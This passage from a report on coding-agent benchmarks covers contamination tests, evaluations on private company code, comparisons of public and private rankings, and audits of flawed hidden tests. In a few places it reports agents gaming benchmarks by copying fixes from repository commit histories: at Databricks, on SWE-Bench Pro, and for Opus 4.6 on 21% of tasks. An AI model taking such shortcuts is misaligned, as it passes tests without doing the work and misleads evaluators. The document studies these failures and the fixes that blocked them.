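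| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |

Gemini's 14-point fall is the largest, but Chen and colleagues tested that model only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorization. For the other models, changing names lowered scores more than any other single change, and rewording the issue made little or no difference.

The agents also took many more steps. In the two models that Chen and colleagues analysed, over 80% of the extra steps were spent exploring the code. On one Django task, an agent took 217 steps instead of 37 and then submitted the same patch. Much of the benefit of familiarity seems to be knowing where to look. In *RepoMirage*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern, with GPT-5 opening only one file in 54% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it resolved.

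Names may also prompt models to recall memorised answers. *When Names Disappear* (2025) gave models familiar programs with new inputs and asked for the output. The models sometimes gave the output for the old input instead. They did this far less often, and in many cases never, after the experimenters changed the names.

A disguise might also lower scores just by making code harder to read. To check, Chen and colleagues disguised the 110 fresh tasks as well. If *K* and *K*′ are the resolve rates on known tasks before and after the disguise, and *F* and *F*′ are the same rates on fresh tasks, then

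effect of familiarity ≈ (*K* − *K*′) − (*F* − *F*′)

For GPT-5.4-mini this is (46.8 − 35.6) − (17.3 − 17.3), or 11.2 points. The control is small, with one model that solved only 19 of the fresh tasks. If the disguise had lowered its score by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, it would have solved four or five fewer, and chance could hide a loss of that size. The number of steps is more convincing evidence, rising by 76% on SWE-bench Verified but only 8% on the fresh tasks. The experiment can't separate the effect of remembering solutions from that of knowing the repositories, because new names interfere with both.

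Other rewriting experiments are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues changed the SWE-bench Verified repositories without changing what the code does, and the average resolve rate of eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%. But they routed imports through four extra files, planted near-copies of the file that needed fixing and moved constants into separate data files, which would slow down even a human programmer who had never seen the original. Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, found that rewrites which preserve behaviour also make agents worse at finding flaws, and that results differ even between neighbouring versions of the same code. Some of these drops in score may therefore come from sensitivity to how the code is written, rather than from agents no longer recognising code they had memorised.

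### Harder tasks and worse tests

In Chen and colleagues' figures, familiarity seems to explain only part of the gap between GPT-5.4-mini's scores on SWE-bench Verified and on the fresh tasks. The scores are almost 30 points apart, and the disguise accounts for about 11 of those points. The other 18 must come from harder tasks, worse tests or things the model remembered despite the disguise. Attributing the whole gap to contamination would overstate its effect, perhaps by a factor of more than two.

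The choice of tasks can change scores a lot even when nobody has published the solutions. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents 100 newly written tasks, almost all set in public repositories. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 67.3% on them, more than 30 points ahead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On DeepSWE, whose tasks are also new, the two models score within a point of each other. The gap probably differs between the benchmarks more because of task selection and scoring than because of memory, since Vrdoljak and colleagues chose final tasks that were difficult for current models, and they give partial credit.

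Flawed tests can lower scores more on private code than on public code. *Harness or Model?* (2026) describes a benchmark with 179 tasks from four private codebases. The tests for about 30 of them refer to internal parts of the program by exact name, so an agent that solves the problem but uses a different name fails. A model might remember the right name from a famous project, as GPT-5.2 did with `edit_only`, but it can only guess the name in private code. An agent can therefore program just as well on private code and still score lower, because of the combination of unfair tests and unfamiliar code.

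Several designs can help to separate these causes:

- Disguise the same tasks, with fresh tasks as a control. The tests and the underlying problem stay fixed, so neither can explain the fall.
- Compare tasks from one repository on either side of the date when a model's training data ends, matched for size, type of change and quality of tests. The model knows the repository in both cases, so a remaining difference points to memory of solutions.
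- Run models with different training dates on the same tasks. Hard tasks should be hard for all of them, while contamination should help only those trained after the fix became public. Newer models are also better in general, so the comparison needs some tasks that none of them has seen.
- Ask developers who know neither codebase to do a sample of the public and private tasks. Their times give a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on what a model remembers.
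- Use new libraries to test dependence on framework idioms. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) chose libraries first released in 2024 for this reason, though newer models will have had more chance to learn them.

### What each defence leaves uncontrolled

Fresh tasks prevent a model from recalling the solution, but only if it finished training before the fix appeared, so evaluators have to keep replacing the tasks. Each new batch may be easier or harder than the last. The model can still be familiar with the repository from training. Collecting tasks automatically also brings in more faulty ones.

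For the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, Deng and colleagues chose projects with copyleft licences, hoping that AI companies would avoid training on them. These licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source on the same terms. They may discourage training but can't prevent it. When OpenAI ran its probe on SWE-Bench Pro, signs of contamination were rarer and no model produced a complete gold patch. The benchmark was about five months old at the time, so its newness may have helped as much as its licences.

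Keeping a list of tasks secret, as Kio did, stops developers from tuning their agents to it. But the fixes were in public repositories all along, so a model could have trained on them without anyone knowing they were part of a test. Keeping the code private as well, as Deng and colleagues did with their commercial tasks, also prevents models from knowing the repository beforehand, but outsiders then can't check whether the tasks are fair or how hard they are. Secret tasks can also become less secret as they are used. Jarmak points out that evaluation material can leak into prompt libraries, retrieval systems and repeated rounds of development as well as into training data.

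Writing new tasks addresses memorised solutions more directly. Vrdoljak and colleagues barred task writers from using any bug already fixed in public, and they withhold 76 of the 100 tasks. But 98 of the tasks are changes to open-source projects, so a model that already knows those projects still has an advantage.

None of this helps if the agent can find the answer during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. Vrdoljak and colleagues hide later commit history from the agent and run it offline.

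A fixed set of new names can also end up in training data. *EVOR* (2024) reports that the model CodeLlama scored 80.2% on the "Monkey" version of pandas without any help, and suggests that it had trained on the renamed tasks, which had been on GitHub since 2022. SchrodingerRepo can generate new names for every run, so memorising one set would help little.

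## Results on private company code, and how far public scores predict them

Several organisations have tested coding agents on private code, where a model can't have trained on the solutions or the repository. Scores range from 3.6% for GPT-4o in 2025 to 87% for Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026. Better models explain only part of that range, since Claude Fable 5.1, which is newer than Opus 4.8, scored 38.8% on a different set of private tasks.

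### SWE-Bench Pro's commercial set

Deng and colleagues work at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. To get private code for SWE-Bench Pro, they bought repositories from startups. They looked for pairs of consecutive commits in which the second fixed a bug or added a feature, and made a task from each pair much as Jimenez and colleagues had done with pull requests. Engineers built an environment to run each project. Deng and colleagues dropped any task whose gold patch did not pass the tests every time, and reviewers removed tests that were too broad or irrelevant to the task.

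Commit messages often contain too little detail to serve as a request, so people rewrote each task from the commits, issues and discussions they could find. In one public example, the agent must add Google Books as a new source of book data for Open Library, the Internet Archive's catalogue of books. The requirements include the name of a function the agent must write, the address for requesting the data, and an instruction to skip a book if Google returns more than one match. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that this much detail may make the tasks too prescriptive. The agents had the same kind of help on the commercial set, so scores there mostly measure whether an agent can carry out a well-specified change in unfamiliar code, and much less whether it can work out what a company wants.

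The benchmark has 731 public tasks, 276 commercial tasks and 858 held-out tasks from 12 other open-source projects. The commercial set has about 15 tasks per repository, compared with about 66 in the public set.

In the first version of the paper, GPT-5 scored 23.3% on the public set and 14.9% on the commercial set, with each agent limited to 50 turns and $2 per task. The top public score in the revised version is 43.6%, mostly because Scale repeated the public runs with 250 turns and no cost limit. The commercial scores in the paper still come from runs with the smaller budget, so comparing them with the new public scores makes private code look far harder than it did in the original results.

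| Model | Public, large budget | Public, small budget | Commercial, small budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 41.8% | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | – | 23.3% | 14.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | 22.7% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42.7% | 17.6% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o | – | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Sonnet 4 loses almost 34 points on private code, as the first and last columns show. About 25 of those points come from the budget and 8.5 from the change of tasks.

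Some of the remaining drops could be due to chance. If two scores have 95% margins of error *m*₁ and *m*₂, chance alone doesn't easily explain a gap larger than √(*m*₁² + *m*₂²). The drops for GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 are larger than that, but those for Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o are not.

Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of navigating enterprise code. They may be right, but they did not match the commercial and public tasks for difficulty. Within the public set, every model failed more than 90% of the tasks from some repositories, while certain models solved over half of the tasks from others, so two groups of public repositories could easily differ by 8 points. The held-out set would make a good control, because if agents also lose 8 points on those 12 open-source projects, the drop on startup code needs no explanation specific to enterprise code.

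### Developers' own requests at Meta

Meta keeps most of its code in a monorepo, a single very large repository. Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues (2026) describe in *REAP* how they turned real requests to a coding assistant at Meta into a benchmark called Harvest. The most common language in its tasks is Hack, which Meta developed from PHP.

A SWE-bench task begins by restoring an old version of the code. This doesn't work at Meta because the agent's tools depend on services that can't be rolled back with the code. Code search covers only the latest version. Command-line tools and compilers expire after 30 to 365 days. The build system relies on whole-repository indexes that last for days or weeks, and rebuilding them for old code may fail.

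Jha and colleagues instead start from today's code and reverse a single past change. If later work conflicts with the reversal, they drop the task. More tasks fail this way as time passes, so they have to rebuild the benchmark regularly. Scores from two editions therefore aren't directly comparable. The rule probably also removes many changes to frequently edited, shared code, which Shayanfar and colleagues found harder for agents.

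The rest of the selection works as follows:

1. Logs record which AI-written code a developer kept. Jha and colleagues use them to find merged changes that came out of exactly one conversation, and for this study they kept only conversations with a single request.
2. They remove automated messages and any request that mentions the solution by its identifier, since the agent could look it up. A language model sorts the remaining requests into 17 types and keeps those that tests can check, such as bug fixes, new features and refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does).
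3. They reverse the change, and a service in the build system retrieves tests that the change is likely to affect.
4. An AI agent reads these tests and discards any with no real connection to the change.
5. They run the remaining tests three times on the reversed code. The first two runs only warm up the system. A test counts as fail-to-pass if the third run fails and its log shows no sign of an infrastructure fault.

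The selection process narrowed tens of thousands of changes to 132 tasks. Two of the researchers checked its filters by hand. The request filter matched their joint verdict in 87 of 100 cases, and the test filter did in 43 of 50. The two had agreed on only 70% of the tests before discussing them, so there may be no clear right answer for the test filter to match.

The order of the steps affected the scores. An earlier version ran the tests once before checking whether they were relevant. Some tests failed because of timeouts or crashes and then passed later even if the agent submitted an empty patch, which raised the scores. The new order also left 132 tasks instead of 108.

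The prompts are the developers' own words. The developers mention internal tools and earlier changes without explaining them. In one prompt, a developer describes a search filter that has stopped working and asks the agent to restore its earlier behavior. In another, a developer asks the agent to find everywhere the code uses a certain type and add a new one by following an existing example. This is similar to finding every place where the billing service computes tax.

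But the selection still favours work that agents can do. Every task comes from a session in which an assistant wrote code that the developer kept and colleagues approved. Requests that developers gave up on because the assistant failed badly never entered the pool. Jha and colleagues accept that their tasks are probably cleaner and better specified than Meta's requests as a whole. The grading is also light. The median task changes 39 lines in two files and has three tests, far fewer than in SWE-bench. Only one of the three is fail-to-pass. With so few tests, an agent could break something elsewhere in the monorepo and still get full credit.

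Five models attempted each of the 132 tasks three times. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 58.2%, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were within about a point of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were clearly behind, and the lowest score was 42.9%. Jha and colleagues advise against choosing between the top three on these results, because their scores differ by less than repeated runs of the same model do. The variation between runs also understates the uncertainty, because every run used the same tasks, and a different set might rank the models differently.

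### How much the harness contributes

Jha and colleagues also ran Opus 4.6 on Harvest with two harnesses. The agent solved more tasks with the advanced harness, which has about three times as many tools as the basic one, including code navigation and diagnostics. File searches made up 31% of the agent's tool calls with the basic harness and 13% with the advanced one.

They then gave the agent instruction files in which Meta's developers had described coding conventions, the build system and local patterns. With the basic harness, the solve rate rose by 6.4 points, or about eight tasks. Agents began to use internal tools that they had ignored without the files, such as specialised test runners, and fewer sessions ran out of steps. The runs also took 32% longer. With the advanced harness, the same files did not help and may have done slight harm. Jha and colleagues think that the better tools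 already supplied what the files described. Eight tasks out of 132 is limited evidence, but the change in behaviour makes their explanation plausible.

If that is right, agents struggle with private code partly because they lack the right tools. A new programmer at Meta would get the company's code search on the first day. A public score comes from an agent with general-purpose tools, so it doesn't measure how much the same model would gain from a company's own tools.

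Other results on harnesses are mixed. *Position* (2026), a paper on what coding benchmarks measure, argues that any one part of the system around a model can shift a score as much as a new model generation does. Sonnet 4's 25-point gain from a larger budget supports this. But the imec aistack team found smaller differences when it tried three harnesses on 64 public tasks from SWE-Bench Pro (Deng et al.). One open model solved between 28 and 33 tasks, depending on the harness, and a second solved 32 or 33 with each. The choice of harness probably matters more in a monorepo with unusual tools than in an ordinary open-source project, though nobody has tested the same pair of harnesses on both.

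### Databricks and its own pull requests

In July 2026, Databricks, which makes software for storing and analysing data, published results from its own code in *Benchmarking Coding Agents on Databricks’ Multi-Million Line Codebase*. Gaba, Mathur and colleagues took recent pull requests that were written by people, came with good tests and stayed within a few modules. They rewrote each description to state the problem and any constraints but not the solution. They graded each patch by running every test that depended on the files in the original change.

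They reviewed the tasks by hand and repaired some of them. One test required an exact string from a program whose output varies, so they rewrote it to check behaviour instead. They also clarified task descriptions that left out information the agent needed.

A few early scores were suspiciously high. When Gaba and colleagues read the logs, they found that an agent could look up the correct solution in the repository's history, even though the code's privacy had kept the solution out of the training data. They then cut the working copy off from the repository during each run. Jha and colleagues warn of a related risk at Meta, where a tool for viewing local changes could show an agent the reversed patch.

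Opus 4.8 passed 87% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 5 passed 81%. GLM 5.2, a model with freely available weights, was statistically tied with Opus 4.8 and cost $1.28 per task instead of $1.94. Sonnet 5 has a lower price per token than Opus 4.8, but it used 1.9 times as many tokens and cost more per task, at $2.09. Switching the harness changed the cost of some models by more than a factor of two but left quality about the same.

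The 87% is evidence that by mid-2026 a model could usually complete sound tasks in Databricks' large codebase, which it had never seen. It does not mean that Databricks could hand over 87% of its engineering work, because the filters excluded changes that spread widely and changes without good tests, and people had already made each request clear.

### Real-SWE and other company benchmarks

Real-SWE gave much lower scores. Specific Labs licensed code from companies whose products include an events app with over 200,000 users and a financial service that has processed more than 100,000 bank statements. The agents work with databases, cloud services and, in some tasks, business tools such as Slack and email. The instructions are brief, but Specific Labs says anything the grader requires is stated or reasonably discoverable.

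| Model | Harness | Real-SWE score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 38.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex CLI | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini CLI | 31.2% |
| GLM 5.3 | Claude Code | 28.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | Grok Build | 23.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Muse Code | 23.8% |
| Kimi K3 | Kimi Code | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex CLI | 16.2% |

Each score is an average over ten tasks with eight attempts at each. Eight attempts at one tax problem are much less informative than attempts at eight different problems. For Fable 5.1, the margin of error is about 11 points if every attempt is independent, and about 30 if the model always solves or always fails each task. The true margin is somewhere in between, so the exact order of the eight models is uncertain. Specific Labs also has a commercial interest in the benchmark. The low scores show that strong models still fail some business tasks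 most of the time, but not how common such tasks are.

*Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google* (2025) compares two kinds of bug within one company. Automated systems reported some of its 178 bugs, all from Google's internal tracker, and people reported the rest. The researchers adapted an agent to Google's monorepo, with commands for searching its index and for compiling and testing code. The machine-reported bugs were about as complex as those in SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of SWE-bench, while the human-reported bugs were more complex. Although all 178 bugs are private, a company that tested only the machine-reported ones would have had a test much closer in complexity to a public benchmark.

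Cursor, which makes a coding tool, takes the tasks in its CursorBench from its own engineers' sessions. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the requests are ambiguous, involve several files, and include planning and code review as well as editing. Epoch AI lists most models separately at each of several levels of reasoning effort, with the average cost and number of steps. Readers are therefore less likely to mistake a larger budget for a better model, which is easy to do with the SWE-Bench Pro scores.

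### Why the scores differ so much

The table compares the four evaluations described above with scores for several models. The range for SWE-Bench Pro includes newer results from its leaderboard.

| Evaluation | Tasks | Request | Grading | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues, commercial set | 276 changes from 18 startup repositories | Rewritten, with detailed requirements | The projects' tests, after human screening | 3.6% to 51.5% |
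| Jha and colleagues, Harvest | 132 merged changes from Meta's monorepo | The developer's own words | Usually one to three tests | 42.9% to 58.2% |
| Gaba and colleagues | Recent changes at Databricks, each within a few modules | Rewritten to state the goal | All dependent tests, some repaired by hand | 81% to 87% for two Claude models |
| Specific Labs, Real-SWE | 10 business tasks on licensed code | Brief, with details left to discover | Behaviour that is stated or discoverable | 16.2% to 38.8% |

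All four sets of code are private, so privacy can't explain why scores differ between them, and neither can newer models. Fable 5.1 scores less than half as much on Real-SWE as Opus 4.8 does at Databricks, even though Fable 5.1's predecessor, Fable 5, scores higher than Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Verified (95.0% against 88.6%, according to their developer).

Task selection is probably the largest cause. Databricks kept changes within a few modules, while a single Real-SWE task can span several services. Harvest includes only tasks for which an assistant once produced something usable. SWE-Bench Pro leaves out small edits, which are a large part of ordinary work. At Databricks, about a quarter of engineers' requests to coding agents were low complexity and another 60% were medium.

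The wording of the request matters too, but these studies can't show how much, because no two of them give the same task in different words. Informal prompts don't always lead to low scores. Harvest's requests are full of unexplained local terms, yet the best models solve a larger share of them than of the carefully specified tasks in SWE-Bench Pro's commercial set. The median Harvest change is small, which may make up for the vague requests.

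Faulty tests can raise or lower a score. At Databricks, the strict string test failed correct answers until someone rewrote it. At Meta, tests that had failed by accident gave agents credit they had not earned. OpenAI could estimate how many of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks were broken because it could inspect them. Outsiders can't inspect a private benchmark, so they have to trust that its owner has checked the tasks as carefully.

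A company can therefore learn very little about how agents would perform on its own billing service from a score of 87% or 39% on other companies' private code. It would first need to know whether its requests are more like those at Databricks or those in Real-SWE.

### Whether public scores predict the ranking on private code

SWE-Bench Pro, by Deng and colleagues, offers the best data on how models rank on public and private code, because Scale runs many of the same models on the benchmark's public and commercial sets. The commercial leaderboard had 14 entries on 14 September 2026, according to a copy by Morph, a company that sells access to coding models. Eleven of those models also have a public score. Two of them, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4, had a small budget in the commercial run and a large one in the public run, and excluding them leaves nine models.

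| Model | Public | Commercial | Drop in points | Public rank | Commercial rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 | 2 | 4 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.1% | 32.2% | 13.9 | 5 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.9% | 23.4% | 22.5 | 6 | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43.3% | 18.0% | 25.3 | 7 | 9 |
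| GPT-5.2 Codex | 41.0% | 27.7% | 13.3 | 8 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.9% | 23.8% | 6.1 | 9 | 7 |

Spearman's rank correlation uses the difference *d* between each model's two ranks. Six of the nine models move by two places, so the squared differences add up to 24, and with *n* = 9 models

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 24) / (9 × 80) = 0.80

This correlation seems to support using public benchmarks to predict results on private code. It is close to the 0.83 correlation between the two versions of FrontierCode, and one of the two sets compared here is private.

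But nearly all of the agreement comes from the gap between the top four models and the other five. The same four models lead on both the public and commercial sets, so in all 20 pairs that match one of them with one of the other five, the model with the higher public score also has the higher commercial score. Among the 16 pairs within the two groups, this is true of only nine, barely better than chance. A company could use the public scores to rule out the weaker group but not to choose within either group.

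Some of the gap between the top four commercial entries and the others may come from the harness, because Scale ran the top four with mini-swe-agent and the others with an earlier harness. Gemini 3.1 Pro, just below the top four, apparently changed harness between the two sets, since Deng and colleagues' public leaderboard marks its public run as a mini-swe-agent run. Some public runs also had the smaller budget, according to the leaderboard's notes, which don't name them. GPT-5.2 may be one of them, since it scores 12 points below the older GPT-5. Another problem with the public scores is that models could look up some answers. One mini-swe-agent user reported that Opus 4.6 did this on 21% of 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, using the project's history, before the harness's maintainers closed the loophole.

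Chance accounts for some of the reshuffling. The commercial set is small, so its scores have margins of error of about 5 or 6 points. The 8-point gap between first and fourth place on that set is just within the noise, but the 11-point gap between fourth and fifth is outside it. No model clearly beats another on the public set and clearly loses to it on the commercial set. But a clear public lead can disappear. Opus 4.5 is 16 points ahead of GPT-5.2 on the public tasks and level with it on the commercial ones.

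Harvest gives a second comparison, with five models. The public leaderboard and Harvest have the same top three and bottom two, but the gaps between models differ. GPT-5.4 leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by 13 points on the public set, but the two are practically tied at Meta. Gemini leads Sonnet 4.5 by only 2.5 points on the public set, which is within the noise, but by a clear margin at Meta.

The two private evaluations also differ on this. Opus 4.6 is 15 points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro on startup code and about one point ahead at Meta. The harness may account for some of this difference. Still, a company that distrusts public benchmarks and relies on another company's private one instead may be no better off.

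### Whether public scores predict the level

Predicting a model's private score from its public one requires a known rule for converting between them. On SWE-Bench Pro, the nine models' scores on commercial code are between 42% and 91% of their public scores. Only Opus 4.6's drop is small enough to be noise, though GPT-5.2's is borderline. The difference between the smallest drop (4.8 points) and the largest (25.3 points) is also much too large to be noise. Applying the same reduction to every public score would therefore give badly wrong predictions for some models, unless differences in harness and budget explain most of the variation.

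Whether models score higher or lower on private code than on public tasks varies by company. On the public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, Anthropic reports 69.2% for Opus 4.8 and 63.2% for Sonnet 5. Both models score 17.8 points higher on Databricks' private code. GLM 5.2 is about 7 points behind Opus 4.8 on the public tasks but level with it at Databricks, so adding 17.8 points to its public score would underestimate its Databricks score. At Meta, Opus 4.6 solves 58.2% of the tasks, compared with 51.9% on Scale's public set.

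Real-SWE shows the opposite. In September 2026, Scale released a cleaned-up version of the public set with 642 tasks. Scale Labs' leaderboards list Fable 5.1 at 99.1% on that version, using Claude Code as its harness. With the same harness, Fable 5.1 scores 38.8% on Real-SWE. This 60-point gap is far too large to be chance, even though Real-SWE has only ten tasks. A manager who took the public score at face value would expect about one failure per hundred requests, but would see about sixty on work like Real-SWE's.

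The public benchmark has also lost most of its use for ranking models because scores are near 100%. Scale's top three models on the cleaned-up set are within 0.3 points of each other, and each score has a margin of error of about half a point. Their order wouldn't help a company choose between them, although they might perform quite differently on its billing service.

Even a private benchmark is only a stand-in for the requests that developers make every day. Jha and colleagues built Harvest partly because comparing agents by giving them to different groups of developers takes weeks and can disrupt the developers' work. Cursor combines CursorBench with measurements from live use, and says that its private tasks match developers' outcomes better than public benchmarks do. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but its method is right, because comparing scores with the results of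 real work is the only direct way to measure how well the scores predict those results.

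## Task descriptions and hidden tests

Anyone who turns a real change into a benchmark task has to decide how much to tell the agent. The people who made the change knew the code and had often discussed the request, so the original wording could be short. When finance asks for charities to pay no tax, a programmer on the billing team knows without asking that the exemption also covers refunds and that the monthly accounts export needs its tax line. An agent given only finance's request may follow it exactly and still fail hidden tests for refunds and the export.

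Adding the missing details to the description makes the test fairer, but also makes it a poorer measure of whether the agent can find local knowledge for itself. For example, if the description says to keep a tax line of zero for the export, the agent no longer has to discover that another program reads the invoices.

### Tests that require more than the request does

Programmers usually write tests to check one particular change, so the tests can depend on details that no user asked for. In its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI gives an example from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user reports that pyreverse, the part of pylint that draws diagrams of a program's classes, ignores type hints (notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds). The programmers who fixed this wrote a helper function, `get_annotation`, and their tests import it by name, but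 the user's report never mentions that name. An agent could make the diagrams show exactly what the user wanted and still fail, because without a function of that name, Python stops with an error while loading the tests, before running any of them.

Tests can also cover work that the description leaves out. In sympy, one pull request fixed three separate problems with `nthroot_mod`, a function that finds the solutions of *xⁿ* ≡ *a* (mod *p*). The benchmark's description mentions only one of them, that the function misses the solution *x* = 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*, but the tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described problem correctly but failed on the other two.

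Both tasks would be fairly easy to repair. A better pylint test would run pyreverse and examine the diagram, and the sympy description could mention the other two problems. Neither repair would reveal much local knowledge. An agent that studied pylint's code might guess that a new helper's name should start with `get_`, but it could hardly be sure of the rest of the name.

### OpenAI's two audits

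For the February audit, OpenAI chose 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details, as in a pylint task. In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention, as in a sympy task. Another 5.1% had assorted other flaws.

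The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 had struggled with, and comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. An agent that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%, and the top score at the time was 80.9%. So most of the apparent room for improvement may have been tasks that an agent could fail without doing anything wrong. All of these tasks had passed OpenAI's 2024 screening, which suggests that these faults are hard to spot just by reading.

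OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro followed in July 2026. It covered the 731 public tasks and had three parts:

1. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks.
2. Agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, investigated each flagged task several times. They could search the repository and run the tests. A researcher then made the final decision, and judged 200 tasks (27.4%) broken.
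3. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task. This review found 249 broken tasks (34.1%).

The estimate of about 30% lies between the two results. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true figure could be higher. OpenAI sorted the faults into four categories:

- Overly strict tests enforce details of the implementation that the prompt doesn't specify.
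- Underspecified prompts omit requirements that the tests enforce and that an agent could not reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests check too little, so an incomplete solution can pass.
- Misleading prompts contradict the tests or point towards the wrong behaviour. The Decoder describes an Open Library task whose prompt calls for one space where the hidden test expects two.

Low-coverage tests raise scores, while the other faults tend to lower them. Models can therefore pass some broken tasks. The best model had passed 80.3% of the public tasks, or about 587. Even if it solved every sound task, at least 56 of its passes were on broken ones, or 105 if the engineers' count is right. It may have passed some because the tests were lax, and others because it guessed, remembered or looked up the missing detail.

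With this audit, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro that it had made five months earlier. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) objects that OpenAI published its findings but not its verdicts on individual tasks. Without those verdicts, others cannot check OpenAI's judgements or recalculate scores using only the sound tasks. Ganhotra wants all leaderboards and companies' internal benchmarks to disclose the hidden requirements that their tests assume.

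Others had found similar faults earlier. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted on the forum LessWrong the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark, describes using Claude to audit 100 random tasks. One task is to let people join an online forum with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an address. In another, the project's original code had confused "is not one of" with "is one of". The tests date from before the correction, so they fail any agent that gets it right. A commenter who had audited the whole set estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

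The post also criticizes SWE-Bench Pro for "requirements inflation". Many of the benchmark's requirements lists include details of the reference solution that no test checks, which makes the tasks easier but no fairer.

Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE, published its own audit of SWE-Bench Pro in May 2026. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that this audit also found tests that reject patches that behave correctly. Datacurve has an interest in finding fault with a rival benchmark, but OpenAI, which had recommended SWE-Bench Pro, reached much the same conclusion.

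### What faulty tests do to a score

*Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (Lu, Zeng et al., 2026) measured how often the tests pass incorrect patches or fail correct ones. GPT-5.6 Terra attempted 50 tasks from each of two benchmarks, three times per task, and GPT-6 Astra judged whether each patch was correct.

| Benchmark | Patches judged correct | Patches that passed the tests | Correct patches rejected | Incorrect patches accepted |
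|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 53.3% | 54.7% | 32.5% | 40.0% |
| DeepSWE | 12.0% | 26.0% | 27.8% | 19.7% |

If *c* is the share of patches that are correct, *r* the share of correct patches that the tests reject, and *a* the share of incorrect patches that they accept, then

pass rate = *c*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *c*)*a*

On SWE-Bench Pro, the test results were wrong for 36% of the patches, but the numbers of correct patches rejected and incorrect patches accepted were nearly equal, so the score was close to the true share of correct patches. DeepSWE's tests produced fewer errors, but its score was more than double the share of correct patches. Most of the patches there were incorrect, so accepting even a modest fraction of them raised the score a lot.

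The errors also shrink the differences between agents' scores. If one agent writes correct patches 10 percentage points more often than another, and the tests err at the same rates for both, its score will be only 10 × (1 − *r* − *a*) points higher, which is 2.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 5.3 on DeepSWE. With a gap this small, the worse agent can easily score higher by chance.

These calculations depend on GPT-6 Astra's judgement, which may also be wrong. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) used other models to find incorrect patches that had passed the tests. Two people checked 15 of those patches, and one judged 10 to be incorrect while the other judged 12 to be. If GPT-6 Astra also rejects some correct patches, DeepSWE's score is less inflated than these calculations suggest.

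### What an agent can fairly be expected to work out

In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI distinguished reasonable ambiguity, which an agent can often resolve by studying nearby code and the repository's conventions, from true underspecification. To see where the line between them might fall, suppose the hidden tests for the charity request check the following:

- Totals follow the company's rounding. Every other sum of money goes through one function, so the code answers the question and the test is fair.
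- The accounts export still receives a tax line. This is fair if the agent can open the export's code, but not if that code is in a repository the agent can't see.
- Each exemption appears in the audit log. If half of the existing tax functions write to the log and half don't, competent newcomers would disagree about which to follow.
- The new function has the name `is_charity_exempt`. Nothing in the repository settles this, so the test is unfair.
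- An exemption takes effect from the next invoice, because the accountants once asked for that by telephone. An agent can learn this only by asking someone.

Whether a test is fair depends on the wording of the task, what the agent can see, and whom it can ask. A benchmark that supplies only a repository can fairly test a tacit convention that has left clear traces in the code or its history, but not knowledge that exists only in people's heads. Naur considered such knowledge an essential part of what a programmer knows.

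A detail that the surrounding code settles can look like a missing requirement to reviewers who see less of the repository. OpenAI's engineers formed their first judgement from the prompt, the tests and the gold patch, which may be one reason they called more tasks broken than the investigator agents did. This wouldn't explain the largest difference between the two reviews, which was over low-coverage tests.

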